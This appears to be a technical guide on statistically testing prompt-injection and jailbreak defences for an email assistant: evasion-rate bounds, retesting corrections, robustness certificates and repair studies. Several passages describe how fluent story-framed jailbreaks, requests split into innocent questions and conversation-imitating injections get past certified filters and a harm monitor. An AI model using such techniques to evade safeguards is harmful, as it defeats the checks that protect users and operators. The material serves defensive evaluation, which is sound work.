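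If a tester runs five attack methods and counts a case as lost when any of them succeeds, there is one result per case and one bound, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Separate bounds for each method can understate the overall risk. Five methods could each succeed on a different 4% of cases, so an attacker who tried them all would succeed on 20%.

An operator may still want to show that every method's rate is below 5%. It is enough for each method to pass its own test at the usual 95% level. If any method's rate is 5% or more, that method has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all five pass is also at most 5%.

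Choosing the best of several defences requires a correction for multiple comparisons. If an operator compares ten new filters with the old one and none is better, the chance that at least one will look significantly better at the 5% level can be as high as 40% when the comparisons are independent. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for a set of intervals that should all hold at once. For k comparisons, it raises each interval's confidence level from 95% to 0.95^(1/k), which is 99.5% for ten.

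### What a robustness certificate adds

A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical guarantee about every attack in a defined set, including attacks nobody has found. It can therefore put an upper limit on the strongest attacker's evasion rate, which a search can't do, but only for attacks in that set.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examines several jailbreak defences that come with a guarantee. One of them, Erase-and-Check, defends against attackers who add text to the end of a harmful request. It removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the request. When the added text is at most d tokens long, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence catches these attacks at least as often as the filter catches the original requests.

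The proof holds for any string of that length, however long the attacker searched for it, but the guarantee is limited by the filter's own errors. Erase-and-Check's reported certified detection rates were 92% and 99% with two different filters. With the weaker filter, 8% of harmful requests could get through without any attack.

Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its guarantee applies to attacks that stop working after a certain number of character changes. Certificates of this type often also use the Clopper–Pearson bound, here as a lower bound on how often randomly altered copies give the majority result. If the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval must exceed one half, the defence needs at least six copies, even if they all agree. Because the defender chooses the random changes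 after the attacker has chosen the prompt, the calculation holds for any prompt. An evasion rate, by contrast, depends on which cases and attacks the tester sampled.

Neither guarantee covers fluent jailbreaks, because they don't meet the theorems' conditions. If the attacker rewrites the whole request as a scene in a story, there is no added string to remove, and changing a few letters doesn't alter the request's meaning. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from public sources and tried them on six open-weights models. Removing more tokens didn't change the attack success rate, and changing random characters increased it.

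They found the same with a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. Its stopping rule is provably close to the fastest possible if the average score rises once an attack begins. When attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, the score didn't rise, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

A certificate for one component rarely extends to the whole pipeline. The email assistant's injection filter might have a guarantee against strings of up to 20 tokens added to an email, but the attacker can usually write the entire email. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the model does with text that the filter lets through. Proving anything similar about the model would require a precise description of every text that might mislead it, and nobody has one.

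It is easier to prove things about simple rules outside the model. If the sending tool can only reach addresses inside the company, no prompt can make it send a forecast elsewhere, as long as the rule has no bugs and the assistant has no other way to send data out. The operator can check that rule by reading the code, then use the test cases for goals that the assistant's permissions still allow, such as sending the forecast to the wrong colleague.

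## Deciding on release and testing again after a change

An operator can act on a confidence bound only if they have decided in advance what result is good enough. In the following invented example, an operator wants to replace version 1 of the email assistant with version 2, which has a newer model. The release rule is that the one-sided 95% upper bound on the evasion rate must be below 5% for a named search program with 200 queries per case.

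| Version tested | Attacks | Cases the attacker won | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Replayed from version 1 | 3 of 300 (1%) | 2.6% | Looks like a pass |
| 2 | New search | 66 of 300 (22%) | 26% | Fail |
| 3 | The 66 that beat version 2 | 0 of 66 | 4.4% | Looks like a pass |
| 3 | New search | 9 of 300 (3%) | 5.2% | Fail |
| 3 | New search, larger sample | 18 of 600 (3%) | 4.4% | Pass |

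The tester starts by sending version 2 the attacks that beat version 1, because this takes almost no effort. They succeed in 3 of 300 cases, and the upper bound of 2.6% on the evasion rate would satisfy the rule. But that bound only covers attackers who send old emails unchanged. When the tester reruns the search on the same cases, this time querying version 2, the attacker succeeds in 66. The static-to-adaptive gap is 21 percentage points. Even the lower bound on the evasion rate is now about 18%, so version 2 would still fail the rule with a larger sample.

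The developers read the 66 transcripts, retrain the injection filter on them and tighten the final check. All 66 attacks fail on the new version, version 3. Putting 0 of 66 into the formula gives an upper bound of 4.4%, but that bound means very little because the developers built the repair to stop those same emails.

For the next search, the tester draws 300 new cases because the developers have seen the old ones. The attacker succeeds on 9 of them. The repair has clearly helped, but the upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 5.2%, so version 3 fails.

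Version 3 may still be good enough. A 300-case test is passed only if the attacker wins at most 8 cases, and a pipeline with a true evasion rate of 3% would pass only about 45% of the time. With 600 cases, the limit is 20 wins and the same pipeline would pass about 73% of the time. A 90% chance of passing would take about 900 cases. The operator chooses 600 new cases, leaves version 3 and the search program unchanged, and calculates the bound once at the end. The attacker wins 18 cases, again 3%, but the upper bound is now 4.4%.

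### Retesting until the system passes

Adding cases to the same sample and stopping as soon as the pipeline passes invalidates the bound, just as repeated looks at the results do. After 9 attacker wins in 300 cases, 11 more cases without a win would have brought the bound below 5%. But even if the true evasion rate were exactly 5%, the attacker would lose 11 cases in a row 57% of the time.

Running a complete new test each time has the same fault, though the effect builds up more slowly. A pipeline with an evasion rate of exactly 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing one 300-case test. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one pass is 29%, and over twenty it is about 50%.

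The 600-case test in the example is also a retest, so the operator has to allow for it. As with planned early stops, they can divide a total error allowance, such as 5%, among the tests. If test i has an error rate of αᵢ, the chance that any of k tests passes a pipeline that should have failed is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_k

For this to work, the operator must fix the shares in advance, freeze each version before testing it and use new cases every time.

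Three tests in the example could have led to a release: the search on version 2 and both searches on version 3. The replays don't count because, under the rule, a release can't be approved on the basis of a replay. With an equal share of 1.67% each, every test needs a 98.3% upper bound below 5%. For 18 wins in 600 cases, that bound is 4.9%, so version 3 still passes, but with 19 wins it would have failed.

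An operator who doesn't know how many tests there will be can give the first one half of the allowance, the next a quarter, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But the third test's share would be only 0.625%, and 18 wins in 600 cases would fail. An operator who wants unlimited retries therefore needs a larger sample or a safer pipeline.

A new version number shouldn't reset the allowance. Otherwise, the developers could change one word of the system prompt after every failure and try again, with the same chance of a lucky pass as if they had changed nothing.

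### Which changes need a new search

Operators rarely leave a released system alone for long. A new search is necessary whenever a change could alter which attacks work:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may obey wording that the old model ignored | New search |
| New or retrained filter | It misses different texts | New search |
| Different filter threshold | Other texts reach the model | New search, and ordinary tasks |
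| Edited system prompt | The model may treat untrusted text differently | New search |
| New tool or wider permission | The attacker can pursue new goals | New cases, then a new search |

Even a small edit to the prompt can greatly change how often attacks succeed. In the replay of old contest emails described earlier, removing the prompt's warnings more than tripled the attacks' success rate. A stricter filter threshold is the mildest change in the table, because any email that passes the stricter filter would also have passed the looser one. But removing an email can change how the model handles the rest, and a stricter filter will block more harmless mail.

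Retraining can also make a system more vulnerable to attacks that the tests don't cover. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test that used only tool results would have shown an improvement.

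Replay is still a quick way to check that fixed vulnerabilities stay fixed. The operator can run the stored attacks on every new version, and any success shows that a vulnerability has returned. Replay can also rule out a version before anyone runs a new search. If the old attacks had succeeded in 30 of 300 cases on version 2, the lower bound of about 7% on the success rate would already have broken the rule.

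The operator should send each stored attack many times. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 90% chance of failing a single replay, and the operator needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Damianakis and Psounis used replay as a quick check on three defences. They took one successful attack from each AgentDojo scenario they had broken on Qwen3.6-35B and resent it once, unchanged, with a defence added. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, 7.7% of the attacks succeeded with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. They call these rates lower bounds because they didn't adapt the attacks to the defences. Under a 5% limit, the results would be reason to doubt Progent and ROPE, but not to approve DRIFT.

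### What happens after a repair

Some of the best recent evidence on repairs comes from the game *Tensor Trust*, where players protect a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and try to trick other players' models into granting access. Players can read the full text of every attack on their account. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They grouped the attacks into families of near-copies and followed what happened after a family first broke a player's defence.

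Where players changed their defence within a week, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell from 52% to 22% after the change. Against other players, the same families succeeded 25% and 26% of the time over the same periods, so the attacks had not stopped working everywhere.

The 52% and 22% come from partly different breaches. Only 309 breaches had a further attack before the change, while 1,243 had one afterwards. In the 218 breaches with attacks both before and after, the success rate fell from 54% to 24%. It fell from 75% to 40% when each breach counted equally, regardless of its number of attempts. In a comparison using 203 breaches, success fell by 24.5 percentage points more for players who had made a repair than for other defenders, with a 95% interval of 13.3 to 36.2.

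This evidence is still observational, because players chose whether to repair their defences and attackers chose whether to come back. The players who made repairs may have been more skilled or more committed. The 203 breaches involved unusually popular attacks, and five families accounted for 45% of the weight in the estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model under attack 78% of the time, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

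The study also measures resistance to old attacks, because a thoroughly rewritten attack would count as a new family. How similar an attack has to be to count makes a large difference:

| Later attacks counted | Extra fall in success after a repair |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 47.4 points |
| Very close copies | 37.8 points |
| Close copies (the main definition) | 24.5 points |
| Looser copies | 16.5 points |

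Each row uses a somewhat different set of breaches, so the comparison isn't exact. But the pattern is what one would expect if players mostly repaired their defences against the wording they had seen.

Many repairs didn't stop even the exact text that had caused the breach. That text still succeeded 36% of the time after the change, compared with 86% before. Owners tested the attack family on their own defence in only 42% of the breaches where they returned within a week. Replaying the attack before deploying the new defence would have exposed many of the failed repairs.

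Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what it would take for repeated testing and repair to close every hole. Suppose there are N possible attacks. In each round, testers find any attack that still works with a probability of at least ε. The developers repair whatever the testers find before the next round, and no later update undoes a repair. The chance that at least one attack still works after t rounds is then at most

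N × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, it takes about 990 rounds to bring this below 5%. Even that assumes productive testing, because if all 1,000 attacks work at the start, a 1% chance of finding each one means finding ten in the first round, on average.

In the email example, the new search tests whether there are attacks left to find. Replaying the 66 attacks checks the repair, and replaying them on every later version checks that the repair lasts. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a regression test may stay in a database after the defence has started failing it again, so the operator has to run the stored attacks and act on the results.

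The assumption about discovery is probably the hardest to satisfy. A search that only rewrites one template may have no chance of finding some attacks, and the formula's guarantee then doesn't cover them. New tools and longer conversations also keep adding possible attacks. Majumdar and Chavan show that testers may then eventually find and close each attack while some other attack is always open. An operator can't wait until no attacks are left, so they have to base the release decision on an evasion rate for the version at hand.

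In the researchers' numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten the time a system stayed compromised without reducing the chance of a compromise.

### When the defence fits the test attacker

Even with new cases, the pipeline can overfit to the tester's search program if the tester uses the same one on every version. The developers gradually learn how that program attacks, and the pipeline may become good at stopping it while remaining weak against others. He and colleagues found that training on one attacker's output made an unfamiliar family of attacks more successful. They also measured whether a more varied attacker would help.

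The researchers divided the attacker's training into phases of 50 steps. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on ChatInject, a family of attacks they had kept out of that phase. When they rewarded the attacker only for success, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20.0% to 25.0% over the run. When they also rewarded unfamiliar strategies, it fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The evidence for variety is modest, because the final rates are close and the second run started with a much higher success rate. But testing on the training attacks alone could not have shown how well the defenders would resist ChatInject.

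The attack success rate can also fall while every method of attack still works. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, an automated attack program that counts distinct vulnerabilities. The defence MELON removed 18.8% of those vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most, but none of the three defences reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

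A general search for attacks can miss a weakness to one particular technique. Damianakis and Psounis also report a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%.

The remedy is to keep at least one attack method out of development. A separate team can run it, preferably using a different model to write the attacks, and only on versions that are ready for release. A case counts as lost if either the search used in development or the reserved method succeeds.

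Suppose a repair lowers the familiar search's success rate from 22% to 3%, but the reserved method's only from 20% to 14%. Most of the improvement is then specific to the familiar search. If the developers also study the reserved method's successful attacks and fix the weaknesses they exploit, that method becomes part of development, and the operator needs a new reserved method for the next release.

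### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge a claimed evasion rate:

- the exact version of every component, and which safeguards were on
- how the tester chose the cases, how many there were and which ones the tester left out
- the attacker's method, writing model, prior knowledge and feedback signal, and whether the search ran against this version
- the query budget per case, any training beforehand, and the number of accounts and days
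- the number of cases won and tested, with separate figures for replayed and re-optimised attacks
- how the judge decided what counted as a success, and its error rates
- the confidence bound, its level, whether it is one-sided, and what counted as one observation
- every earlier test for this release, including the failures, and how the operator shared the error allowance
- the results of the checks on the search's strength
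- whether the developers had seen the attack method before
- how many harmless inputs the pipeline blocked and how many ordinary tasks it completed.

The report should describe the attacks without printing them in full. Chen and colleagues found that when an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks in circulation that the player hadn't received. The researchers propose testing whether a description of the technique would let people repair their defences without giving them a working attack. An operator can give the full texts to an auditor separately.

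### What developers disclose

Developers publish some of this information in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. These results differ so widely that any one of them could mislead if reported alone. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

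The later card for Opus 4.8 also names an adaptive attacker, Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports that on coding tasks, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the model alone and 2.09% succeeded with safeguards on. Another Anthropic card has separate sections on adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browser use, and on a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks.

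OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 distinguishes between routes of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for injections sent directly through chat and higher attack success rates for those arriving through tools and outside content. The result for tools and outside content is the relevant one for the email assistant.

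A success rate can mislead if it has the wrong denominator. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded. That percentage can be far lower than the share of environments in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

The card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, shows why intervals matter. Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agentic safety were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent draws from the situations users face, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%.

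Comparisons between developers' models may depend on whether the attacks were new. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder attributes the test to Gray Swan. The test probably used the benchmark that Damianakis and Psounis discuss, from which Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks written by contestants in a public competition. If so, the figures measure resistance to old attacks, and a new search against Opus 5 could succeed considerably more than 2.0% of the time.

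Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning in Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". They report that Anthropic also runs adaptive tests for coding and computer use, under assumptions that deliberately favour the attacker. An operator comparing models should therefore look for the adaptive results first and check that the attackers had the same number of attempts. The operator will still need to run their own search for attacks, because a developer's card can't cover the operator's prompt, filters and tools.
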